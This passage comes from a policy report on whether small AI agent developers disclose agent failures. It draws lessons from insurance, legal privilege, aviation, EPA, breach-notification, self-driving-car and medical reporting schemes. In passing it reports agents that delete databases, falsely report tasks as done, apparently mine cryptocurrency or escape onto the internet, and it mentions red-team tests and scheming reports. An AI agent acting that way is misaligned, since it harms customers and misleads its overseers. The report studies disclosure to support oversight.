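The risk of spreading a harmful method is the best reason to withhold something, though it seldom justifies complete silence. NeurIPS tells authors who expose a security vulnerability to follow the disclosure procedure of the system's owner, which usually means letting the owner fix it first. A group can also describe what an agent did while leaving out the exact prompts. Even a general description of a worm like the one the University of Toronto group built might help an attacker. But most accidents, such as a deleted folder or a false report of success, don't involve a dangerous method that needs to be kept secret.

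### A safe harbour for testing

Longpre and others proposed that the major AI developers promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith, or suspend their accounts. Some companies instead offer special access programmes, for which they choose the researchers and can leave out their harshest critics. Longpre and others consider these programmes an inadequate substitute because they admit too narrow a range of people, have too little funding and depend on the companies' own interests.

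Progress since then has been slow. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief based on the proposal, reports that none of the seven developers it assessed offered full protection. It also says that companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which connects businesses with outside security researchers, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Companies can use its ready-made wording to authorise good-faith tests and protect the people who run them. It protects researchers only where a company adopts it, and there seems to be no public list of the AI developers that have, so researchers still have to read each provider's terms. Many company policies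 that protect security research contain little about other kinds of unsafe behaviour.

Attempts to get legal protection have also had limited success. American copyright law restricts breaking digital locks, and the Copyright Office considers exceptions every three years. AI researchers asked for one in the last round, with support from the Department of Justice and members of Congress. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's article on the outcome is fairly titled *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The next round is not due until 2027. Even with an exception, a provider could still have closed a researcher's account.

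Even a widely adopted safe harbour would mainly help with deliberate tests. It would protect a university group that tries to make a startup's coding agent delete a database, but it would do little for a group whose own agent deletes something by accident. Researchers could therefore publish many more papers about failures they provoke but hardly any more about unexpected ones. Small developers could still learn from tests they cannot afford to run. However, some might dislike having strangers test their products, and a startup with no security staff would have to handle whatever the researchers found.

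### Non-profits that look for failures

Small safety non-profits have the strongest reasons to publish agent failures, because finding them is often the purpose of the organisation. One example is Transluce, the laboratory that traced agents' suspicious activity back to March 2026. A startup that reports that its agent deleted a database may lose a customer, while a non-profit that discovers the same failure in someone else's product gets attention and gives donors who worry about AI a reason to keep supporting it. This is an inference from what these groups do and who pays for it, since nobody seems to have measured how funding affects what they publish.

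A non-profit would have different incentives when the accident is its own. An organisation that warns others about runaway agents would look careless if one of its test agents got onto the open internet. It might be at least as tempted as a startup to say nothing, particularly if it depends on a large developer for access and wants to seem trustworthy.

One objection is that groups rewarded for finding failures will favour striking examples over typical ones. Suppose a non-profit gave an agent 500 ordinary office tasks and found that it falsely reported 15 of them as done. Most buyers would learn more from that result than from a story about an agent mining cryptocurrency, but the story would reach many more people. The reaction to the ROME paper shows this temptation. The LessWrong post presented the case as confirmed, and commenters rightly objected that nobody had confirmed it and that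 the paper did not establish why the model had acted as it did. Still, the post probably led more people to read page 15 of the paper than the abstract did.

Shapira and colleagues said they wanted to show that serious weaknesses exist, for which one example is enough, and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. They described 11 failures and five cases in which the agents resisted, for example by refusing to help fake the sender of an email. These 16 cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the researchers chose which ones to write up and the 11 failures could have come from 50 attempts or from 5,000.

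Examples of failures can inform some decisions even without a failure rate. An engineer deciding whether to let an agent reset an email account needs to know only that it might do so at a stranger's request. But eleven vivid examples are of very little use to an insurer pricing insurance for that agent, because they don't show how often it fails.

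## What developers, buyers and insurers say and ask for

No one seems to have published a study in which small developers of AI agents explain why they report failures or keep quiet about them. Legal advice is the best-documented pressure to keep quiet, but the evidence for it comes from companies that suffered cyberattacks. There is much less evidence that startups stay silent to protect their reputation, or that customers, investors and insurers ask them about past failures.

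### What practitioners have told researchers

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. About two thirds of the studies used interviews, with 27 participants on average. More than 120 found that practitioners lacked the knowledge or training to do responsible AI work well. The review's main findings do not cover why companies keep failures quiet. Some companies use incidents reported by users in their internal audits, but this does not share information outside the company. The review excluded studies that looked only at academic researchers, so it offers no evidence about university groups.

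*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) asked developers of AI-based software what they would do next if they found a failure in a product already in use. Developers could answer fully by describing the repair, without saying whether they would tell anyone outside the company.

Product managers interviewed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of generative AI use, mostly chose responsible practices that took little time and suited their existing incentives. In the study's survey, about 80% of product managers had adopted at least one responsible practice. The most common were protecting private data (46.9%), taking training (42.6%) and asking about a model's limitations (38.3%). Publishing a failure takes more time and doesn't suit those incentives, so few product managers would probably volunteer to do it. This is an inference from what they said about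 other practices, and the study was not specific to small companies.

*RealHarm* (2025) reviewed publicly reported failures of applications built on language models and found that damage to reputation was the most common harm to the organisations using them. Because publicity damages reputations, a sample of only publicly reported failures is biased towards this harm. The researchers acknowledge that their method probably influenced the result.

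Confidentiality is another plausible reason for silence, though nobody has measured its effect. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected users' reports of AI misbehaviour posted on X, suggests that confidentiality may make professional developers unable or unwilling to share transcripts. The researchers mention this as a possible gap in their data and did not ask any developers about it.

The evidence that people want more reports is clearer. Interviewees for *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) learned about incidents from news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches. Apart from the project's own aims, they most often asked for more incident data and better ways to search it. It is unknown whether developers feel any pressure from this demand.

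### What British firms do after a cyberattack

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* offers much better numbers for comparison, though it covers cyberattacks, not agent failures. Researchers questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, according to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*. The survey excluded sole traders.

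Among businesses that had noticed a breach or attack, 40% told someone outside the business about the most disruptive one. This apparently includes firms that told only their IT or security provider. Excluding those firms, 204 businesses in the sample told someone outside. Of these, 26% told a bank or card company, but only 5%, or about ten firms, told customers. Those ten are roughly 1% of the 970 businesses that described a particular breach.

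The businesses that told nobody gave these main reasons:

- It was not significant enough: 72%
- They did not know whom to tell: 10%
- They did not think it would make a difference: 5%
- They dealt with it internally: 3%

Fear of reputational damage is not on this list, which is some evidence against the idea that embarrassment keeps firms quiet. But most of the breaches were minor. The typical business recovered immediately and reported no cost, and only 3% of affected businesses said their reputation had suffered. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to admit in a government survey that they had hidden something embarrassing.

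A blocked attempt to delete a database resembles these minor breaches, and a startup could easily decide that it wasn't worth reporting. An actual deletion is different because the startup would have to admit that its own product caused the harm, whereas the businesses in the survey were usually victims of an attacker.

Small firms in the survey were less prepared for incidents than large ones, though there is no breakdown of outside reporting by company size. Only 21% of businesses with fewer than ten employees had a formal incident response plan, compared with 76% of large businesses. Among small businesses, which would include the 12-person startup, 44% had guidance on when to report externally. For some of those without guidance, a clear address for reports might help more than a promise of legal protection.

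Firms' stated intentions were a poor guide to what they did. When asked what they had done or would do after an incident, 47% of businesses mentioned telling their suppliers, but only 8% of the 204 that reported a real breach told suppliers or business partners. The businesses may have been imagining something worse than the breaches they had, but a future survey of agent developers should still ask about their last failure rather than a hypothetical one.

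### What customers ask for

Contracts between startups and their business customers are usually confidential, so outsiders cannot easily count how many mention agent failures. Developers' published material suggests that buyers care more about data security than about agent failures. Staufer and colleagues found that companies selling agents to businesses define safety mainly through compliance and data protection, and much less through tests of the agent. If customers' questionnaires have the same focus, a startup could answer every question truthfully without mentioning that its agent once deleted a database.

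Many customers may not ask anything. Slaughter and May's *Government publishes the 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey* reports that 14% of British businesses reviewed the risks posed by their immediate suppliers, and 7% looked further down the supply chain. Large and medium-sized businesses were much more likely to do so. These figures cover cybersecurity risks from suppliers of every kind, but they suggest a startup selling to banks will face more questions than one selling to small shops.

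Some evidence suggests that startups' partners influence their behaviour. *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) quotes a survey by Bessen and colleagues of AI startups less than ten years old. Of these startups, 58% had adopted AI principles. Those that shared data with high-technology firms, or had dealt with privacy regulation before, were more likely to have principles and to make sacrifices for them, such as turning down business. The partners may have insisted on this or chosen startups that were already careful. The sacrifices listed do not include disclosing a failure.

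When a contract requires notice, its wording affects which incidents the startup must report. Like SAFE's draft list, a clause about "unauthorised access" might not cover the deleted database. A clause about any unintended loss of data would cover the deletion, but not an attempt that was blocked. A customer who wants to hear about near misses would have to ask for them explicitly, and the startup would have to keep logs that record them.

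Even a well-written notice clause mainly helps the customer who signed it. If the startup has 40 customers and notifies only the one that lost its data, the other 39 keep using an agent with the same weakness. Other developers learn nothing, and if the notice is confidential, the affected customer cannot warn them. A large customer could reduce this problem by requiring the startup to report failures at any of its customers, with the names removed.

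A startup could also hold a certificate for its agent without publishing any failures that happened between tests. Trout and colleagues report that some standards for agents already require technical tests every quarter. A buyer would learn much more from certification under these standards than from a data security certificate, but it would still show only that the agent passed its tests.

### What investors ask for

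Investors also check companies in private before investing, and what founders have told researchers concerns ethics in general. In *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one interviewee from an AI startup said that some investors liked its ethical approach and others "were turned off by it". The remark predates today's agents and is not about past failures. At most, it suggests that founders cannot assume all investors will reward candour.

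Companies listed on American stock exchanges must describe their main risks in public filings, but most startups never have to. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with such filings, so it had to leave out private companies, even though OpenAI alone was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The researchers also could not tell whether an incident missing from the filings had cost the company nothing or whether the company had left out the cost. If an investor does ask a startup about its agent's failures, the answer will normally stay private.

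### What insurers ask for

Insurers could put more pressure on startups than investors do, because they need to know how often agents fail before they can price cover, but so far most don't seem to ask. Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was "silent", meaning it came from policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. They quote a description of insurers who don't know their exposure because "they're not asking those questions and they have no data". Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses, which removes their reason to ask.

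Many contributors to the paper work for insurers, and its lead author works for a company that specialises in insuring AI. They would benefit from a larger market, but this finding does not make their industry look good.

Insurance policies written for agents would require startups to reveal much more. The paper lists questions that insurers might ask, including how independently the agent acts, which systems it can access, and what its incident logs and near-miss procedures look like. This list is mostly a proposal rather than current practice. A startup could also satisfy the near-miss question by showing that it has a procedure, even if nobody has ever used it.

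The paper proposes this formula for the price:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms are the cost of a failure, the chance of one per unit of use, and the amount of use, which together give the expected loss. The next two adjust for the agent's design and the industry it works in. The accumulation term accounts for the risk that one fault, for example in a widely rented model, will cause claims from many customers at once.

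Suppose the startup's agent completes 600,000 runs a year and deletes a database once in a million runs, costing $50,000 each time. The expected loss is 0.6 × $50,000, or $30,000 a year. If the three adjustments cancel out and the insurer wants a 20% margin, the premium is $30,000 / 0.8, or $37,500.

If the startup then reveals several blocked deletions and the insurer doubles its estimate of the probability, the premium rises to $75,000. The startup might reduce this by giving the agent read-only access. Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and the full discount would lower the premium to $56,250. The startup would still pay $18,750 a year more than if it had not disclosed the blocked attempts. An insurer that sets prices this way discourages disclosure unless it also rewards developers for disclosing or detects those that don't.

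Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could base prices on their own tests of the agent, so that a startup would gain less by hiding its history. Insurers could also charge less to applicants who give testers deeper access. Required logs would let an insurer check a claim against what the applicant had said. This matters because applicants often answer questionnaires incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose, and an insurer can usually refuse to pay if an applicant lied about something important.

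Such thorough checks cost too much for most small policies. The paper therefore predicts that insurers will rely increasingly on automated tests and on data from model providers, such as which tools an agent calls and how often the provider blocks its requests. An insurer might then notice a problem before the startup does. Other developers would benefit only if insurers shared what they learned, but insurers have historically kept data private when it might give them an advantage in pricing.

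Trout and colleagues doubt that insurers or voluntary schemes can persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputation, and so want governments to require some disclosure. Their view is plausible, but they present no evidence from developers to support it.

### What lawyers keep out of writing

Insurance can also lead a company to write less down. Trout and colleagues warn that companies and insurers sometimes bury investigation findings so that nobody can use them as evidence of negligence. The main evidence is from cyber insurance. For *Lessons Lost* (2023), Woods, Böhme and colleagues interviewed 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators and 16 people from insurance.

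An American company with cyber insurance typically reports an attack to a hotline run by a law firm. A lawyer there recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list and often hires them on the company's behalf. This helps the company argue that the findings are confidential, because American courts protect some communications made for legal advice and some material prepared for a lawsuit. Without that protection, customers who sue can demand to see the investigators' report.

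Most of the lawyers discouraged formal reports or preferred to give recommendations orally. One said, "If I know there's likely to be litigation, we don't produce a report." Another used to get a written report in about 75% of cases. After a court ordered Capital One to hand over a report on its data breach, that lawyer went without one in at least 75% of cases. One investigator said lawyers ask for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, and one of the largest American cyber insurers sees a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims. Each figure comes from a single person or company, but lawyers, investigators and insurers all described the same practice.

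Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) write in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that lawyers often refuse to share documents with insurers, regulators or the police because doing so could end the documents' legal privilege. All three also worked on *Lessons Lost*, so their account does not independently confirm it. Privilege has since become less reliable. In *Privilege Under Pressure*, Dissent (2025) reports that lawyers at Greenberg Traurig advise companies to assume that privilege will not protect their communications with a forensic firm, which gives companies another reason to write less.

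Trout and colleagues see no reason why AI should be different, though nobody seems to have tested this on agent failures. A 12-person startup without insurance may have no lawyer involved on the first day of an incident, so its engineers might write a frank account before anyone advises them not to. If the startup bought insurance with a similar hotline, they might never write it. But Woods and colleagues think insurers' help is most valuable to firms with few resources and no plan. Their interviewees disagreed about whether the lack of written advice makes repairs less likely, and the study did not measure this.

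Few cyber incidents lead to lawsuits, so Woods and colleagues suggest that insurers could ask for written reports on minor incidents. Such reports could still be used against a startup later, even if they cover only near misses, which seem ideal for reporting because nobody has lost anything. If the startup's agent later deleted a customer's database, a file of earlier attempts would help the customer prove that the startup had known of the danger.

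Schwarcz and colleagues propose a broader solution that would keep the investigation confidential even when no lawyer is involved, but require companies to disclose specific evidence about what happened. After a deletion, the startup might have to hand over the agent's logs, but its engineers could discuss their own mistakes in writing without the customer's lawyers being able to quote what they wrote.

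## What reporting schemes in other industries show

Reporting schemes for AI agents are too new to show what makes developers use them, but aviation, pollution control and medicine have had reporting schemes for decades. Their record suggests that people report their own failures when they expect someone to find out anyway and when reporting lessens the consequences. A small AI developer often has good reason to think nobody will find out, and no regulator can promise that the developer's customers will stay if it reports. None of this evidence concerns AI agents, and little of it distinguishes small firms from large ones.

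### How aviation's scheme works

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Similarly, when a startup quietly fixes its agent after a blocked deletion, other developers get no warning.

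The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and punishes pilots, set up a reporting programme in 1975. A former director of the scheme that replaced it told AOPA, a pilots' association, that the programme received no reports in six months (*Safety through confidentiality*). The airline pilots' union said the FAA could not be the one to receive the reports. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the scheme, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

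FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current procedure:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a form. A separate strip on it carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA screens the form. It passes reports of accidents to accident investigators and reports of crimes to the Justice Department, with a copy to the FAA and the names still attached.
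3. For all other reports, staff may phone the reporter to fill gaps.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or the people in the story. In the published reports, the airport is often called "ZZZ".
5. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone. It can still hear about a violation from another source, such as a controller who saw it, and then the pilot can produce the strip. The FAA may record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

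- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot reported within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

A similar scheme for agents would accept the startup's report of the blocked attempt to delete a database. The actual deletion would probably count as an accident, and the scheme would pass that report on with the startup's name attached. SAFE borrows from aviation but also includes actual harm, so it covers cases that the aviation scheme leaves to investigators.

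Because NASA's system excludes accidents, it also leaves out most events that could lead to lawsuits. Gailmard and colleagues, who compared 11 American reporting systems, list a shield against civil liability among its protections. But the FAA's own document waives only the penalties that the FAA itself would impose. It does not protect someone who files a report from being sued by a passenger, and a startup that fears lawsuits from its customers would need that kind of protection.

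### Whether the waiver makes pilots report

The Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has collected over 2.3 million. NASA has issued about 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In one case, pilots complained of blinding glare from a solar power plant in the California desert. After NASA issued an alert, the plant's operators repositioned the mirrors.

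*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) gives the best history of the waiver. It describes an FAA scheme for reporting near collisions that ran from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically, and the FAA abandoned the scheme. When NASA took over in 1976, the number of reports is said to have risen about tenfold. The evidence for both the fall and the rise comes mainly from testimony by industry groups that were fighting to keep immunity. The tenfold rise is also hard to reconcile with the 1975 programme having received no reports, unless the comparison is with an older scheme.

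Immunity was probably not enough by itself. The failed 1975 programme also seems to have offered a waiver, but its reports went to the FAA, which pilots distrusted because they believed it had manipulated data from an earlier study of near collisions. The move to NASA changed who received the reports and strengthened the promise of immunity at the same time, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

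Immunity also made enforcement harder, and in 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. Bond said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but had lost another 116, about a quarter of the total, because of immunity. Supporters replied that in a sample of about 3,300 queries from the FAA, covering all of aviation, only 175 matched a report on file. They also said the FAA had lost some of its cases by failing to ask NASA in time. Bond also complained that one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation, though a safety researcher might consider that good practice.

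The two sides compromised. Until 1979, one report protected everyone involved in an incident. After that, it protected only the person who filed it, and a pilot with an earlier violation lost the protection. Eisenbraun worried that reports would change in character or stop coming. Instead, the number of reports grew from more than 5,000 a year to 94,302 in 2017. Online forms and increased air traffic must explain part of the growth, but the much narrower waiver clearly did not end the scheme. AOPA also says that about 42% of reports involve no broken rule, so those reporters had no penalty to avoid.

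This weakens the case for offering small developers complete forgiveness. A limited promise from a recipient they trust may work nearly as well, though pilots had a union to tell them they could trust NASA.

### What ten thousand reports a month cannot measure

NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports. FAA's *Business Rules* puts the share of reports that enter the database at less than 20%, and AOPA puts the share that appear online at about 7%. Expert reviewers choose the public reports, so a count of them partly measures what the reviewers found interesting.

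Even the full count of reports does not show how many dangerous events occurred. In February 2026 NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots but only 260 from mechanics. Mechanics may make fewer mistakes, be fewer in number, or be less used to filing. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution with any statistical claim that rests only on how common such reports are. The scheme is good at revealing that a hazard exists, and a second report from the same place strengthens the evidence, but it cannot give an insurer the failure rate.

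Charter airlines offer a closer comparison with startups because many are small. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a shared programme through which its members' employees report safety problems. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) counted 1,072 reports from 292 members in six months, an average of fewer than four each. An operator could learn little from four reports but may find patterns in a pool of a thousand, and small AI developers would have the same reason to share theirs.

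The foundation's monthly figure fell from 210 reports in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggested several causes, including the end of winter weather, safer operations and less willingness to report. The figures are consistent with all of these. The organisers of a scheme for agents would have the same difficulty interpreting their first fall in reports, and would be tempted to announce that agents had become safer.

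### Pollution: a discount for firms that confess

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an Audit Policy since 1995 that can reduce the fine for companies that find and disclose their own violations. Part of the fine reflects how serious the violation was, and the rest reflects the money the company saved by breaking the law. EPA waives all of the first part if the company meets nine conditions, one of which is that it found the violation through a systematic search. If the company meets only the other eight, EPA waives 75% of that part. EPA may still collect the second part in either case.

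Suppose a factory faces a $50,000 penalty for the seriousness of a violation and saved $10,000 by committing it. If it said nothing and an inspector found out, it would pay $60,000. If it disclosed the violation, it would pay at most $10,000 with the full reduction and at most $22,500 with the partial one. The lower penalties give firms a reason to look for violations, which a duty to disclose does not do by itself.

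The EPA's main conditions are strict. A company must disclose a violation within 21 days of having reason to believe it occurred, and before a regulator would probably have found it. The company must usually repair the damage within 60 days. Repeat violations and those that caused serious actual harm do not qualify. The EPA also promises not to routinely request companies' audit reports, which addresses the fear that keeps lawyers from putting things in writing.

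The EPA originally gave firms ten days to disclose. FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin* quotes the agency's finding that 53 of the first 274 disclosures arrived late, and that about half of the late ones met every other condition. In 2000, the EPA more than doubled the time allowed. The firms that missed the short deadline had mostly been willing to report but slow, and a 12-person startup that is still restoring a customer's data is likely to be slow too.

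The EPA has a more generous policy for companies with 100 or fewer employees, under which it can waive the whole penalty. Small firms hardly used it at first. EPA's *Report to the President* (2020) reprints figures for all of the agency's schemes for small entities, including small towns. By the end of September 1997, over a year after the small-business policy began, 149 entities had applied under these schemes. The EPA had granted relief to 95, rejected 10 and was still reviewing 44. State governments had found another 565 eligible under their own policies.

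Nine out of ten applicants who received a decision got what they asked for, but few of the country's millions of small businesses had applied. The EPA expected more applications as people heard of the scheme, but conceded that many small entities that knew about it might "choose not to call attention to themselves". The known savings came to $896,470, or around $9,400 for each successful applicant, though the agency said this was an underestimate. An owner could reasonably decide that saving that much was not worth drawing the regulator's attention.

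### Whether polluters reported more and behaved better

Researchers disagree about whether inspections and enforcement make firms more likely to disclose violations under the Audit Policy. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. Stretesky, in *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, compared companies that had disclosed with others that had not, and found no evidence that inspections or enforcement made disclosure more likely. The two studies used different samples and methods. The first result fits the economists' condition that people report when the penalty for reporting is below the expected penalty for hiding, but the second is a reason not to treat the first as settled.

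Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* compared the violations that companies reported themselves with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, and often involved paperwork. Companies may have found the penalty discount for self-reporting too small to justify reporting anything serious. They may also have reported small violations to distract inspectors from larger ones, but the comparison cannot establish a motive.

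*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found that facilities that voluntarily disclosed violations went on to comply better with environmental law, and that regulators inspected them less. On average, the reduced scrutiny seems to have been justified. But managers who volunteer a violation may already have decided to clean up. If so, the policy did more to identify careful firms than to make firms careful.

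The EPA can offer companies lower penalties for reporting their own violations because it already fines companies for violations. A startup whose agent deletes a customer's database is seldom fined for the deletion itself and is unlikely to be inspected. Copying the EPA's Audit Policy today would therefore reduce a penalty that small developers don't expect to pay. If a state did start to fine them, the experience of the 1990s suggests that it would receive many reports of trivial incidents and few of serious ones, and that the smallest firms would not report unless someone they trusted had told them it was safe.

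### Data breaches: a duty to tell the victim

Data breach notification laws offer no reward for reporting. California requires a company to notify the people affected and, if they include more than 500 residents, to send the attorney general a copy of the notice. Gailmard and colleagues note that the state publishes these notices and does not protect the company from liability.

American states adopted breach notification laws at different times, which allowed Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) to compare identity theft in each state before and after. Using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average, a modest effect. Complaints are an imperfect measure, because people who have just received a breach notice are more likely to notice a theft and report it. This would make the laws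 look less effective than they are.

The laws may have done more to change companies than to protect individual victims. In 2007, chief security officers told researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, that the laws had led to more encryption and that they studied other companies' breaches to avoid repeating them. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a handful of interviews with people whose budgets had grown. But when a startup doesn't disclose its agents' unsafe behaviour, other agent developers miss the chance to learn from it in the same way.

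Studies of share prices give some idea of what disclosure costs. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) found that companies lost about 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006) found a short-lived loss of about 0.6% from privacy breaches.

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared cyberattacks that companies had disclosed with attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month after a disclosed attack and by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld one came out. The researchers interpreted the larger fall mainly as a sign that managers withhold the worst attacks, which would have lowered share prices more even if companies had disclosed them. They estimated that managers disclosed an attack only when investors already thought one was about 40% likely.

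All of these companies are publicly traded. A startup has no daily share price, and a loss that is minor for a large company could put it out of business. Small firms are also nearly absent from the public lists, because a breach affecting 200 people in California does not have to be reported to the attorney general. The studies support a duty to tell affected customers, which does some good at a cost large firms can bear, but little is known about how small firms behave under the same duty.

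### Self-driving cars: one definition, many readings

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to file a yearly report of every "disengagement" and the miles they drove. A disengagement occurs when the self-driving system fails and hands over control, or when the test driver has to take over for safety. Unlike the aviation scheme, this one collects the total needed to calculate a rate, so anyone can rank the companies by miles per disengagement, and journalists did so every year.

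Ranking self-driving car companies by how often they reported that a test driver had taken over meant little, because each company decided for itself which takeovers had been necessary for safety. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, replayed takeovers in a simulator to see what the car would have done, and used the results to decide which ones to report. A company that reported every takeover would look far worse, even if its cars were identical.

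Apple's report for the year to November 2018 contains both readings. Apple reported about 69,500 disengagements in some 80,000 miles, or nearly one per mile, which made its cars look like the worst in the state. But in July it had begun to count only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. Over the last 56,000 miles or so, it counted 28:

| Part of the year | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
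|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2018, broad reading | About 24,000 | About 69,500 | About 0.3 |
| From July 2018, narrow reading | About 56,000 | 28 | About 2,000 |

The rate improved nearly 6,000-fold in one summer. The car's software may have improved, but not by enough to account for that change.

Agent developers could cause the same confusion. If a law required startups to report each time a human had to stop an agent, one startup might count every rejected command and another only those that would have destroyed data. Companies could also improve their figures without changing their software by testing on easy roads, and a startup could do the same by counting thousands of trivial runs.

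A federal order of 2021 avoids part of this problem by requiring reports of crashes, which are harder to exclude by definition. It covers fully self-driving cars and those with advanced driver assistance, and it originally required companies to report serious crashes within a day. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published the first figures in 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes involving driver assistance. The agency warned against ranking companies by these numbers. Tesla had far more such cars on the road, and its records were more complete because the cars transmitted crash data automatically, while some other manufacturers learned of a crash only if a customer complained.

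### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors, shows what can happen to a firm that reports a failure but omits the worst part. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her. It then misjudged the type of collision and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

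Cruise staff met regulators the next day. They did not mention the dragging but played a video of the crash, hoping regulators would see it there. The law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had sometimes interrupted the video. Cruise's first written reports to the federal safety agency also left out the dragging. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them.

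On 24 October California suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal safety agency and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service at the end of 2024.

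The fines were trivial for Cruise, which had cost General Motors more than $10 billion. Losing its permits hurt the company more, and California could take them away because Cruise needed them to operate. A startup selling a coding agent needs no permit, so no official could stop it in the same way. The nearest equivalent to the regulator is a large customer who discovers that the startup left something important out of its account of a deletion.

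A complete report would have hurt Cruise too, because the dragging was a failure of its own software, whereas the first impact was mostly another driver's fault. Nobody can know whether California would still have suspended the permits if Cruise had reported everything.

### Medicine: telling the patient

Hospitals long advised doctors to say little after a mistake, for much the same reasons that lawyers now give companies this advice after a cyberattack. The University of Michigan's hospitals reversed this policy in the early 2000s and began investigating injuries themselves and telling patients what they had found. If the care had been unreasonable, they apologised and offered compensation without waiting for a lawsuit; otherwise, they explained why the care had been reasonable and defended the staff in court if necessary.

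Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared the years before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 for every 100,000 patient visits and stays, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The hospitals also settled claims faster and spent less on them. However, the study had no control group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during the same period.

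A later study by Kachalia and colleagues (2018) is more convincing on that point because it compared Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with others that did not. Claims and legal costs improved at some of the hospitals and did not worsen at the rest. The large savings in Michigan may therefore be unusual, but disclosure did not lead to the surge in lawsuits that hospitals had feared.

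The fear that disclosure would lead to more lawsuits was reasonable. Studdert and colleagues (2007) predicted that it probably would, because most patients injured by poor care never sue, often because they never learn that anyone made a mistake. If hospitals told all of them and even a small share sued, these new claimants could outnumber the patients whom an apology had dissuaded from suing. The Michigan and Massachusetts programmes suggest that lawsuits need not increase when the hospital offers an explanation and money together.

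An apology alone seems to achieve little. Many US states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) found that these laws did not reduce malpractice risk, and that doctors who do not perform surgery became more likely to be sued. An apology may alert patients to a mistake without giving them a reason not to sue. A safe harbour that protected only the wording of a startup's report could have the same weakness.

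Of the five fields, medicine offers small developers the most practical example, because the hospital tells one affected person and the state does not have to set anything up. A startup could adopt the same policy for when its agent deletes a database or falsely reports a task as done, since the customer, like many patients, may not know that anything went wrong. But Michigan's hospitals had their own insurance fund and could afford to pay compensation, which seems to be the most important part of the policy. A startup with $100,000 in the bank could explain and apologise but might not have the money to compensate the customer.

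### Why a startup is not a pilot

The table applies each scheme's rules to the startup's two cases, as if a similar scheme existed for agents.

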